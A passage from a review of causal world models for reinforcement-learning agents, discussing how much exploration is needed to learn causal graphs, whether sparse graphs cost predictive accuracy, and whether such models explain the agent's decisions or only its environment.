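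A result by Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, gives an idea of how much experience is enough. They study language-model agents that work through separate software modules, such as payment and delivery, and keep an arrow between two modules once they have seen one verified response. Let q be the smallest probability that the agent acts on a cause at a given opportunity, r the smallest probability that the effect is then detected, N the number of opportunities and E the number of true arrows. Then

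probability of missing at least one true arrow ≤ E · exp(−Nqr)

Suppose there are eight true arrows, the agent tries the rarest cause once in a hundred opportunities, and the detector catches half of the effects. The risk of missing an arrow then falls below 5% after about 1,000 opportunities. If the agent tries the cause only once in a thousand opportunities, it takes about 10,000. These figures don't carry over directly to the independence tests of Yu and colleagues, which work differently, but under either method the agent can't learn the effects of an action it never takes. The formula covers only missed arrows, not false ones.

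To vary exploration, Ghosh and colleagues took expert demonstrations in three simulated coordination tasks, with up to four agents, and replaced a share σ of the actions with random ones. As σ rose, the error in the recovered graph fell steadily. The world model's error in predicting outcomes under unfamiliar policies also fell steadily, by up to a factor of about 100 when those policies were adversarial. Across 1,240 trained models, better graphs were associated with better predictions only because both came from more varied data. At a fixed σ, the association disappeared, and a model with no graph predicted just as well. The graph helped only when agents saw part of the state or when the layout changed, and a corrupted graph was worse than none. A graph is still needed to show causal links in a readable form, but it cannot make up for a lack of varied data.

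Random actions are not enough, because some situations arise only after a long run of good decisions. Yu and colleagues trained world models on random play in a StarCraft II task where two soldiers collect 20 pieces of mineral. They found that the data included few states in which most of the minerals were gone, although a planning agent needs to know about those states.

In Lunar Lander, the learned graph gives no causes for "resting", the outcome in which the craft comes to rest. Yu and colleagues note that the policy provided too few opportunities to reveal them. They also conclude that, because resting is absent from every causal chain, it is not an important consideration in the agent's policy.

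This conclusion does not follow, because under the paper's own theorem the correct graph is the same for every policy and so cannot show what an agent with a particular policy is trying to achieve. An arrow that is missing under one policy but not another is a sign of insufficient data. Resting also comes at the end of a flight, so even an agent that always landed perfectly would supply few examples of it among thousands of steps in the air. The environment rewards coming to rest, which gives the agent a reason to aim for it.

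An agent that takes great care never to crash leaves no records of crashes, so the graph will show no causes of crashing. By the same reasoning, one would conclude that the agent doesn't care about crashes, when avoiding them may explain most of what it does. One could test whether resting matters to the policy by training another agent without the reward for resting and seeing whether it behaves differently. For workers and money, Yu and colleagues drew the safer conclusion that the agent had not explored enough.

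### The cost of testing

With n variables there are roughly n² possible arrows, and each needs a test. Each test processes all n variables over N recorded transitions, so the total time grows as n³ N log N. Build-Marine, with seven inputs and six outputs, needs only 42 tests. Yu and colleagues considered the hundreds of variables in the game's original interface intractable.

Their 2024 paper includes timings for GRADER, an earlier method that uses the same independence test, and for CDL, which trains its predictors to work with any subset of the inputs and measures how much worse they do without each one. The paper's new method resembles CDL but lets objects of the same class share arrows. If one marine's position affects its health, the same arrow applies to all marines, and one test covers them all.

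| Task | Variables | Transitions | GRADER | CDL | Shared arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 blocks | 12 | 10,000 | 114 s | 1.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Artificial, 5 blocks | 24 | 10,000 | 927 s | 5.2 s | 2.1 s |
| Artificial, 10 blocks | 44 | 10,000 | 7,000 s | 15.6 s | 2.2 s |
| StarCraft II minerals | 44 | 100,000 | 55,000 s | 210 s | 7.4 s |

GRADER's times grow about as fast as the formula predicts, with twice as many variables taking eight times as long. At 44 variables and 100,000 transitions, one graph takes 15 hours, which is impractical for an agent that has to update its graph repeatedly during training. But the comparison with CDL shows that most of this time is due to the particular test, not the edge rule, which both methods share. CausalXRL also has a faster search, but Zhang and colleagues timed it against two older algorithms, not against this method. Sharing arrows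 makes the amount of computation almost independent of the number of objects, provided that the user can say which objects belong to the same class.

### Where the variables come from

Learning the causal arrows from experience saves an expert from specifying them, but someone still has to choose the variables. In Build-Marine, people reduced hundreds of observations to six quantities with familiar names, which is largely why the explanations are readable. Yu and colleagues name the need for a known factorization as a weakness of their approach. This weakness is common to methods of this kind, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) describes as starting once the state variables are given.

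For agents that work mainly with text, the software can sometimes supply the variables. Song and Cai use a task's existing modules, so the state of a payment or shipment is a named variable. Camera images don't come with named variables, so several recent projects try to learn suitable ones from the images. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) looks for state variables that an agent can control independently, and *Causal-JEPA* (2026) builds its world model around objects. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (BAIZ Team, 2026) infers hidden causes by comparing the current observation with a predicted future. It reports improvements of 10.7% in physical prediction, 16.8% in causal reasoning and 68% in action recognition over V-JEPA 2, a leading world model for video.

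These scores measure how useful the learned variables are to a machine. A variable learned by a network is a list of numbers, and "the third number rises, which raises the seventh" explains nothing until someone works out what the numbers represent. Zhang and colleagues considered programs that discover concepts without supervision and concluded that people would still have to do a lot of grouping, pruning and matching. For CausalXRL, they instead asked experts to name the variables, and the experts chose the number of units of each type.

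## Why might an explainable model predict less well?

A graph with few arrows is easier to read because each equation has few inputs, but an equation that lacks an input may predict less well. Yu and colleagues treat this as one case of a general trade-off between interpretability and performance, an idea they take from earlier surveys of explainable AI. The idea is older than those surveys, and its critics say people have assumed it more often than tested it.

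### Where the claim comes from

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) made an influential early argument that interpretability and accuracy conflict. He compared single decision trees with *random forests*, which grow 50 or 100 slightly different trees and combine their predictions by vote. The forests made fewer errors on all ten datasets. In recognizing letters, for example, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4%. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called the conflict the "Occam dilemma" and advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

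DARPA, the US military's research agency, later charted the claim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals. The chart depicted better-performing learning methods as less explainable. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) wrote that there seemed to be an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, but described their version of the chart as "notional". They also listed causal models among the ways to ease the tension.

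The best-known reply is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). Rudin pointed out that DARPA's chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also asked whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. One counterexample involves COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but three rules based on age and past crimes predict equally well.

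Rudin adds that interpretability can also improve accuracy. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. The missing arrow from workers to money in Build-Marine could be useful in the same way. Anyone who knows the game can notice the gap, which they would not have seen in a dense model, and make the agent explore more.

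### Noise and the choice of readable model

Rudin denied only that the trade-off is necessary, and mainly for structured data with meaningful variables. Rudin (2025) explains when to expect it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. When outcomes are noisy, as in medicine or criminal justice, complex models tend to fit the noise, so analysts have to use simpler ones. Many different models then predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be readable. When the inputs nearly determine the outcome, as in recognizing a chair in a photograph, this argument doesn't apply, and large neural networks dominate.

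*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and McTavish, 2026) reports that, on ordinary prediction tasks, well-optimized single decision trees can match black boxes mainly in noisy domains, and that large collections of trees are often more accurate elsewhere. Even there, most cases may not need the complex model. The paper's method sends each case to a small tree, which either makes a prediction or passes the case to another tree and eventually to a black box. The method matched the accuracy of the large collections while handling most cases with one or a few small trees.

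The size of the gap also depends on the choice of readable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the best black box scored 0.974, a decision tree 0.932 and logistic regression, a simple linear method, 0.358. A neural network designed to be interpretable came within 0.02 of the best black box on six datasets and fell 0.064 short on the seventh. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also found a small gap. Its black box ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input.

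*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated newer additive models of this kind, and a later benchmark study describes its results as strong evidence against the trade-off. However, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still states that more explainable models tend to be less accurate.

These results apply only partly to world models. In many simulated environments, the current state and action determine the next state almost exactly, so Rudin's argument from noise gives little reason to expect a simple model to be as accurate. But a sparse graph is a milder restriction than a small tree or a linear formula, because it limits only which inputs an equation may use. The equation itself can be a neural network of any complexity. The question is therefore how much accuracy the model loses by leaving out inputs.

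### What the theorem proves

Yu and colleagues answer this with a theorem about "well trained" equations, meaning equations that give exactly the right probabilities for the inputs they have. In practice this would take unlimited data. Let v be the output, x the inputs an equation already uses, and z some inputs that one might add. A standard score for a prediction is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. On average, adding z changes this score by

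E[log p(v | x, z)] − E[log p(v | x)] = I(v; z | x) ≥ 0

I(v; z | x) is the *conditional mutual information*, the amount of information z adds about v when x is already known. It cannot be negative, because a perfectly trained equation can ignore an input that doesn't help. Breiman made the same point informally, saying that more predictor variables mean more information.

The vacuum world has examples of both a positive gain and a zero gain. Suppose all eight states are equally likely and the machine picks its actions at random. An equation for clean₁′ that omits position is uncertain only when square 1 is dirty and the machine sucks, because the machine is equally likely to be on either square. This happens one time in six, and knowing the position would remove the uncertainty. The gain from adding position is therefore (ln 2)/6, or about 0.116 *nats*, the unit of information for natural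 logarithms. Once the equation has all three true parents, the gain from adding clean₂ is zero.

A sparse graph that omits all the false arrows but keeps every true cause predicts as accurately as a dense one. It becomes less accurate when a true cause is missing. The theorem therefore does not show that a sparse graph must be less accurate.

In the main text, Yu and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of η, the p-value threshold for drawing an arrow. They first write that a smaller η gives a sparser graph, but two sentences later they write that a smaller η gives a denser and more accurate one. The first statement is correct and agrees with the theorem.

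The proof also wrongly assumes that a false parent never adds information to the true parents already in the equation. That is guaranteed only if the equation includes *all* the true parents. Suppose the equation for clean₁′ lacks position, and the records come from the one-line policy, which sucks only on dirty squares. If the machine sucks while square 2 is clean, it must be on square 1, so square 1 will be clean. The false parent clean₂ therefore adds information about the missing position.

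The theorem doesn't need this assumption, because the formula above holds whether or not the added inputs are true causes. The formula requires only that the looser threshold keep every arrow the stricter one keeps, which it does if both are applied to the same p-values.

### When fewer inputs predict better

With limited data, an extra input has a price, because the program must estimate its effect and will get it slightly wrong. Take the equation

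v = 2a + cb + noise

where a, b and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. If an analyst leaves out b, its effect becomes additional noise. The variance of the prediction errors rises from 1 to 1 + c², which costs ½ ln(1 + c²) nats per prediction, however much data there is. If the analyst keeps b and estimates c from n samples, the estimate has a variance of about 1/n, and its errors cost about 1/(2n) nats per prediction. Keeping b is worthwhile once n exceeds 1/ln(1 + c²).

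| Strength of b (c) | Cost of leaving b out | Samples needed before keeping b pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.112 nats | about 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.00125 nats | about 400 |
| 0 (a false parent) | 0 | keeping b never pays |

The approximation is rough for very small samples, but it shows how a sparse model can beat a dense one. With fewer than 400 samples, dropping the weak cause improves predictions even though the cause is real. False parents can do more damage because there may be many of them. With 1,000 samples, 40 false parents would make predictions worse by about 0.02 nats, which is 16 times the information the weak cause provides. This loss shrinks as data accumulate, but the loss from leaving out a true cause does not.

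In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did exceptionally well on small datasets but less well relative to the other methods on larger ones. More computing time did not help, and the formulas stayed short even when there was plenty of data. Billa and colleagues concluded that the method probably penalized complexity too heavily to capture finer patterns. They also tested lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. It used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression and was not significantly less accurate.

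The same calculation suggests that the best threshold is looser for prediction than for reading. At the break-even point, c is about 1/√n, which is one standard error of its estimate. An ordinary significance test gives such an effect a p-value of about 0.32. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore discard many weak causes that would improve predictions.

The settings that Yu and colleagues chose fit this. For the continuous version of Lunar Lander, they set η to 0.05 for the graph that explains a trained agent, but to 0.4 when they used the world model to train one. If the test's p-values are accurate, a threshold of 0.4 lets in about 40% of all false arrows. They write that they can train an agent and explain its decisions with exactly the same model. They did so for Build-Marine, where η was 0.15 for both purposes, but for continuous Lunar Lander they show readers a graph built with a stricter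 threshold than the one they used for training.

A sparse graph should help most at the start of training, when an agent that learns from scratch has the least data. But the independence test is also least reliable then. The test needs at least 1,000 transitions to be reliable, and in Build-Marine the agent collects only 120 per round of training, so it doesn't have enough until the ninth round.

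### When the policy changes

The theorem compares models on the same kind of data they were trained on. But an agent's data change whenever its policy does, and a false parent that used to improve predictions can then make them worse.

The vacuum world without position shows this too. Suppose three models learn from the one-line policy's records, with the eight states equally likely, and each predicts whether square 1 will be clean. All three take clean₁ and the action as inputs, and two take one more. The table gives their mean squared error when square 1 is dirty and the machine sucks, first under the one-line policy and then under a policy that acts at random.

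| Additional input | One-line policy | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| clean₂, a false parent | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| position, the true parent | 0 | 0 |

Under the one-line policy, the second model, which has the false parent, learns that sucking while square 2 is clean always leaves square 1 clean. Under a random policy, the agent sometimes sucks on a clean square, so this rule fails half the time and the model becomes the worst of the three. The model with the true parent is unaffected because its equation describes how the floor works under any policy.

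A dense model receives both position and clean₂ as inputs, so with enough varied data it would learn to ignore clean₂. But a network may rely on the wrong input even when the right one is available, as the dense Build-Marine network did when it used game time to predict the number of supply depots. If a new policy stopped building depots, such a model could keep predicting more of them.

Model-based learning keeps changing the policy. In each round, Yu and colleagues' program updates the policy 20 times on simulated data before collecting more real data, so the policy moves away from the one that produced the real data. They limit the effect of this shift by refitting the equations every round and keeping the simulations short, at most five steps in most environments and ten in Build-Marine. They also cite earlier findings that causal models generalize better than dense ones, but they don't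 test generalization in their own experiments.

Whether a sparse graph reduces accuracy depends on which arrows are missing. Leaving out a true cause leads to a lasting loss of accuracy, unless the cause is too weak to estimate from the available data. Leaving out a false parent usually doesn't reduce accuracy, and can improve it when data are scarce or the policy changes. But a false parent that stands in for a missing cause is useful as long as the policy stays the same.

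### Other ways to be readable

The number of arrows is only one measure of how explainable a model is. Rudin argues that no single definition of interpretability works for every field, and that sparsity is useful in some domains but not in others. A model can also be readable because the effects of its inputs add up, or because an output can only rise as a certain input rises. An additive equation with ten inputs might be easier to follow than a neural network with three, since a reader can look at each input's curve separately.

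In the graphs of Yu and colleagues, a reader can see from the arrows that money affects the number of barracks. But the equations are networks, so the reader would have to try different values to find out how much money a barracks requires. Replacing the network with a short formula would make this visible, but it could reduce accuracy even if the graph had every arrow right. The theorem does not cover this loss, because it assumes that an equation can take whatever form fits best.

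## How much accuracy do causal world models give up in practice?

Yu and colleagues tested the trade-off by training agents with their sparse causal model and with two dense ones. The agents earned similar rewards. This is encouraging for using one model for both training and explanation, but the tasks were small. In later studies, causal graphs sometimes helped a great deal, but using a single fixed graph sometimes gave worse results than using none.

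### Four small tasks

The program redrew the causal graph every three to five rounds of training. The policy learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Most of the agent's practice took place in simulation, as the published settings imply:

| Task | State variables | Real steps in total | Simulated steps per real step | Threshold η | Result compared with PPO alone |
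|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 40,000 | about 100 | 0.1 | learned faster |
| Lunar Lander, discrete | 7 | 480,000 | about 34 | 0.3 | learned faster |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 7 | 480,000 | about 34 | 0.4 | similar rewards, steadier learning |
| Build-Marine | 6 | 24,000 | about 340 | 0.15 | higher final rewards |

One of the dense models was an ordinary neural network that predicts every output from all the inputs. The other used the same attention-based networks as the sparse causal model but had every possible arrow in its graph. Both dense models shared the causal model's advantages over PPO alone, and all three had very similar learning curves in all four tasks. The comparison with the second dense model is more informative because it differs from the causal model only in its graph.

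Yu and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of final rewards or prediction errors, so readers can't tell exactly how much reward or accuracy the sparse graph loses. The reward curves can also hide differences between models. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step until the pole falls. Once every agent can keep the pole up for a whole episode, they all earn the same reward, even if some have better models.

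The causal graphs also weren't very sparse, so sparsity had little chance to reduce accuracy. In the standard equations of Cart Pole, 11 of the 20 possible arrows are real, so even a perfect graph would include more than half of them. In the two Lunar Lander tasks, the loose thresholds would have let in many false arrows as well.

In Build-Marine, both models may have missed the effect of workers on money. The sparse graph had no arrow for it, and a dense model that learns from equally narrow experience can't learn it reliably either. Similar rewards would then mean that neither model had taken advantage of this effect.

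### Errors that take several steps to appear

These experiments simulated at most ten steps, so small errors had little time to accumulate. Causal chains to more distant rewards depend on longer predictions.

The model in *Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) broadly outperformed ten others, most of them densely connected, at predicting one, five and ten steps ahead, and its lead grew with the number of steps. It receives images of a few objects in a world where heavier objects can push lighter ones, and it builds a new graph at every step. Two small policies trained by reinforcement learning choose which objects interact and which of them the interaction affects. Models were scored on how often the predicted state was closer to the true state than to any other state in a reference set.

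The researchers then replaced the learned arrows in the causal graph with random ones. The score fell by no more than 0.27 percentage points for predictions one step ahead, but by 8.45 points for predictions ten steps ahead. These figures come from only two training runs with three objects, few enough that a random pair is often correct. Even so, a test of one-step accuracy could hardly have distinguished the learned graph from a random one.

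Accuracy over ten steps doesn't guarantee a correct graph either. The simulator records which object pushed which, and the learned graph contained only about 40% of these pushes. When a push occurred, 85% of the graph's arrows correctly ran from a heavier object to a lighter one. The model predicted better than dense ones, but if someone asked why a light block had moved, its graph would often show no cause.

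### When conditions change

Causal models should have a clearer advantage when an agent meets situations unlike its training data, because variables wrongly treated as causes may then stop helping prediction. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) made this argument for CDL, which learns one sparse graph for the whole environment. The paper reported that CDL's model and the policies trained with it generalized well to unseen states in two simulated environments.

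CDL also uses its graph to simplify the agent's task. A follow-up paper, *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes how CDL keeps the variables that an action can change, directly or indirectly, and those that alter an action's effect, and discards the rest. The follow-up method also learns what the reward depends on, since many tasks require control of only one or two variables.

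A single causal graph fits poorly when causes depend on the situation. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. A graph that covers all situations must include an arrow from pushing to opening, which is wrong when the door is locked. In 2024, Hwang and colleagues addressed this with fine-grained causal dynamics learning (FCDL), which groups states and learns a graph for each group.

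Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*. They call the collection of graphs, together with the rule that selects one, a *meta-causal graph*. Their agent earns a bonus for exploring states where the arrows are uncertain, and it tests possible arrows by setting one variable to a new value and observing the others.

They tested the models in Chemical, a simulated system of nodes whose pattern of influence depends on their state. The accuracies below are for unfamiliar states with noise in two or six nodes, in the version of Chemical that switches between a full graph and a fork. The last two columns give the average reward of agents using each model, first in Chemical with two noisy nodes and then in a robot-arm task.

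| Model | Graphs | Accuracy, 2 noisy nodes | Accuracy, 6 noisy nodes | Reward, Chemical | Reward, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | none | 31.1% | 32.4% | 6.5 | 2.10 |
| CDL | one | 35.6% | 42.2% | 9.4 | 1.10 |
| FCDL | one per group of states | 57.8% | 47.7% | 14.0 | 2.77 |
| Meta-causal graph | one per group of states | 63.2% | 50.0% | 14.7 | 3.19 |

Letting the graph vary helped most with two noisy nodes, where it added 22 points over CDL. With six noisy nodes, CDL's single graph was enough to gain 10 points over the dense network. But in the robot task, CDL earned only about half the dense network's reward. Better causal discovery might not have helped, because a model labeled "Oracle", which presumably had the true single graph, did about as badly, with a reward of 0.95.

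The order of the top two methods is uncertain. Over eight runs with two noisy nodes, their accuracies had standard deviations of 14 and 10 points, much more than the 5-point gap between them. Their lead of more than 25 points over the dense network is too large to be due to chance.

These tests favored the newer methods. Chemical is designed to switch between graphs, and Zhao and colleagues' agent could set variables directly, which a physical robot often can't do. Without checks by intervention, its accuracy with two noisy nodes fell to 48.3%, below FCDL's. The comparison also covers only unfamiliar states, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using the graphs under ordinary conditions.

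### Many possible graphs instead of one

Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, give each arrow in the causal graph a probability instead of choosing a single graph. Their method, CADY, first trains a dense network. It then estimates how much each input contributes to each output by adding up the network's sensitivity as the inputs move from zero to their actual values, and converts these contributions into probabilities between 0.02 and 0.98. For every prediction, a second network samples a graph from these probabilities and ignores the inputs whose arrows are missing.

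When sensors were faulty, CADY lost less of its performance than PETS, a group of dense networks that predict together. When one sensor froze early in a trial, the difference was 1.6% in Cart Pole and 6.1% in Pusher, where a robot arm with 20 state variables moves an object to a target. When all the sensors were noisy, the difference was 1.2% in Cart Pole and 13% in Pusher.

In one experiment, Murillo-González and colleagues replaced CADY's random graphs with a single fixed graph, and performance fell by 3.2% in Cart Pole and 5.8% in Pusher. This is fairly direct evidence of how much performance a model loses by using one graph that a person could inspect, though the experiment compared two sparse models rather than a sparse model with a dense one.

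The largest differences came from a simulated wheeled robot that had to complete two missions, the second with a steep climb. The table gives success rates across 40 runs for each combination of noise level and mission.

| Noise variance | Mission 1, CADY | Mission 1, PETS | Mission 2, CADY | Mission 2, PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45% | 68% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 68% | 65% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 75% | 28% | 0% |
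| 0.1 | 97% | 88% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 40% | 3% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Murillo-González and colleagues write that CADY outperformed PETS at every noise level in both missions, but PETS did slightly better at two noise levels in the second. In the first mission, CADY had its largest lead when there was no noise, and PETS improved as noise increased up to a variance of 0.2, so something other than resistance to noise must explain much of the gap.

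One possible reason CADY did better than PETS is that it is smaller. In Pusher, CADY had about 24,000 parameters and PETS had 470,000, and for the wheeled robot PETS was more than 250 times as large. Smaller networks can do better when data are limited, with or without a causal graph. Murillo-González and colleagues tested a smaller version of PETS in only one experiment, on adapting to altered controls, and CADY still did better. Yu and colleagues controlled for size more carefully by using the same kind of network for their sparse and dense models.

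### How sparse are simulated robots?

All these methods assume that the environment has few causal dependencies, at least in any one situation. Researchers had often checked this assumption only in environments designed to test it, such as tasks with immovable objects. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (*Dynamic Sparsity*, 2025) checked it in eight standard robot tasks by reading the dependencies directly from the simulator.

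The test uses derivatives to decide which variables are linked by arrows in the causal graph. If a cart's next position is its current position plus 0.02 times its velocity, then the derivative of the next position with respect to velocity is 0.02, and with respect to the angle of the pole it is 0. The table of all such derivatives is called the *Jacobian*. There is no arrow from one variable to another if the derivative is zero in every state, but a zero in a single state isn't enough to rule one out, because the variable may matter in other states.

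The simulator, a version of the physics program MuJoCo, can calculate these derivatives automatically. Pandaram and colleagues calculated them for a million steps per task, using trained agents that chose their actions partly at random, and counted the dependencies that were absent at every step.

| Task | State variables | Possible state dependencies | Always absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 8 | 64 | 0 |
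| Cart-Pole Balance | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Finger Spin | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Finger Turn | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Cheetah Run | 18 | 324 | 17 (5%) |
| Walker Run | 18 | 324 | 17 (5%) |
| Swimmer | 16 | 256 | 30 (12%) |
| Reacher | 4 | 16 | 3 (19%) |

In four of the eight tasks, every possible dependency appeared at least once. In all eight, each part of the action affected each state variable at some point. A graph for Cheetah Run, in which a two-legged robot runs along a track, would need 415 arrows, far too many for a person to follow.

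The few missing arrows probably reflect variables that don't affect how the body moves. The cheetah's legs work the same way wherever it is on the track, so its position should affect its own next value but none of the other 17 variables. The same reasoning gives 17 missing arrows for the walker, 30 for the swimmer, which can move in two directions, and 3 for the reacher, an arm whose shoulder angle doesn't affect how its joints move. These numbers match the table exactly. Cart-Pole Balance would also be expected to have three missing arrows if its track had no ends, but a single collision with an end would make the cart's position matter.

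Pandaram and colleagues counted a derivative as zero if its size was below 10⁻¹², a cut-off that allows for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. This cut-off applies only to the size of an effect, whereas the threshold η in Yu and colleagues' method applies to the strength of the evidence for it. With η, a weak effect may be missed in a small sample and detected in a large one. A derivative of 10⁻⁹ is a thousand times the 10⁻¹² cut-off, so it counts as nonzero, although a statistical test would almost certainly miss it and an agent would lose nothing by ignoring it.

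A graph without the very weak effects could be much sparser than the exact one and almost as accurate, at least over short periods, so the result doesn't show that sparse models of these robots must predict badly. But this sparser graph would be an approximation, and someone would have to decide how weak an effect must be before an explanation can leave it out.

Many dependencies were also present only some of the time. In Ball in Cup, the robot moves a cup to catch a ball on a string. While the string is loose, the cup and the ball barely affect each other, and many derivatives are zero. When the string tightens or the ball lands in the cup, most dependencies return. The dependencies in the finger tasks change in the same way when the finger touches the object, and those in Cheetah Run change with the robot's gait. These patterns usually last for several steps and then change abruptly, which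 suits methods that switch between graphs.

A graph that holds only for the moment can be short enough to read, but it can mislead people about large changes because its arrows are based on derivatives, which describe the effects of very small ones. While the string is loose, moving the cup slightly has no effect on the ball, so the graph correctly has no arrow from cup to ball. But moving the cup far enough would tighten the string and pull the ball, so someone who used the graph to work out what a large movement would have done would get the wrong answer.

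Pandaram and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks to predict the simulator's next state. The networks had far fewer absent dependencies than the simulator, although a smooth network rarely produces derivatives of exactly zero. When training penalized all dependencies, the networks became sparser but less accurate. When it penalized only those absent in the simulator, they became sparser without losing accuracy. This agrees with the theory that leaving out a variable reduces accuracy only if it is a true parent. However, even giving the networks the true derivatives did not significantly improve their predictions, so the correct structure had little measurable benefit on data like the training data.

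### Larger models and models written as programs

The strongest dense world models operate on a larger scale than most of the models in these comparisons. The Dreamer series learns hidden variables from images and uses a dense model to predict how they change. Its developers have applied it to Atari games and a wide range of control tasks. Yu, Zhao, Murillo-González, Orujlu and their colleagues did not include Dreamer among their baselines. PETS, the main dense baseline in the CADY experiments, dates from 2018. Their results therefore show how causal models compare with dense models of modest size, but not how they would compare with the best ones.

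Dreamer's hidden variables also have no names, so making the connections between them sparse would not by itself produce an explanation.

A world model can also be a program, such as a physics simulator. MuJoCo predicts its own simulated world exactly, and an engineer can read its equations even though they connect almost every variable to every other. A model can therefore be a readable program without having a sparse graph, and vice versa.

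Simulators are accurate because people knew the rules and wrote them down. Learning a program from experience is harder. In tests by Billa and colleagues, for example, symbolic regression did worse relative to other methods on larger datasets.

### Readable policies

Another option is to make the policy itself readable. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate expert neural networks. The small policies were linear formulas, decision trees with up to 128 nodes, trees that test weighted sums of variables, and neural networks with at most two layers of 16 units.

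Small policies usually did best when they acted themselves and were trained on what the expert would have done in each state they reached. Copying the expert's own games worked less well, probably because a small mistake can lead to states that the expert never visits.

Measuring readability with people would have been expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used two substitutes. They rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that carries out one operation at a time, then measured how long it took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. Time approximated the work of following one decision, and size approximated the work of reading the whole policy. The results can differ because a large tree takes up a lot of space, but each decision follows only one path through it. Trees therefore looked more readable than neural networks by time, but not always by size.

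The type of policy that offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward varied by task. In Lunar Lander, it was a small neural network, and policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. In the video game Pong, it was a tree, and only fairly simple policies solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalize.

The small policies almost always matched the experts on classic control tasks, but on average they fell short on larger problems, such as simulated robots and Atari games. None solved Seaquest, a game with 180 state variables, compared with 20 in Pong. The number of state variables was also the best predictor of how long a good policy takes to choose an action. The Seaquest result covers only programs of these types and sizes that learned by imitation, so a different method might still find a readable policy that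 works.

These findings are similar to those for world models. Making a policy readable reduces performance only slightly in small tasks, but becomes harder as the number of variables grows. However, a readable policy explains something different from a readable world model. Kohler and colleagues print, for example, a linear policy for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley to a goal on the right. The policy calculates three weighted sums of position and velocity and takes the action with the largest sum. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, with the car rolling left at a speed of 0.02, the sums are 0.71 for pushing left, −0.98 for not pushing and 0.27 for pushing right, so the car pushes left, away from the goal.

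Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, and since the formula is the policy, it describes the agent's computation exactly. But a reader also needs a model of how the car moves to see that pushing left carries the car higher up the left slope, from which it can gain enough speed to climb the right one.

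## Does a causal model explain the agent or only its environment?

A causal world model shows what follows from an action but not necessarily how the agent chose it, which is the opposite limitation to that of a readable policy such as the Mountain Car formula. Yu and colleagues argue that their system avoids this problem because the agent trains in the same model that is later used to explain its decisions, which they write makes the explanations "more faithful to the agent's intention".

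### What training in the model guarantees

In this system, the policy is a separate neural network. It learns from steps simulated with the world model, but when the agent acts, it turns the current state into an action without using the model. After training, deleting the model would not change the agent's actions, and editing it so that barracks no longer required a supply depot would change only the explanations.

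The arrows in a causal chain therefore describe the environment, and the later actions in the simulation describe the agent's behaviour, because the policy chooses them. Nothing in the chain describes what happens inside the policy network. For example, the one-line vacuum policy never checks square 2, so a chain that ran through clean₂ to the reward would correctly describe the floor and what the machine does next, but not how the policy chose Right.

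Training an agent in the model affects its policy. The Build-Marine agent had little reason to build workers because the model had no arrow from workers to money. An explanation from the same model has the same omission, whereas a more accurate model would include income that the agent never learned to expect. Using one model for both training and explanation can therefore help to show how the agent acquired its habits.

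Even this history is incomplete, because the model kept changing during training and its final version may differ from the one in which an early habit formed. The argument doesn't apply to Lunar Lander, because Yu and colleagues fitted the explanatory model to an agent they had already trained. Their experiments measured how well the method recovered true arrows and how much reward the agents earned, but not whether the explanations matched the policy's computation.

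### Agents that plan with a model

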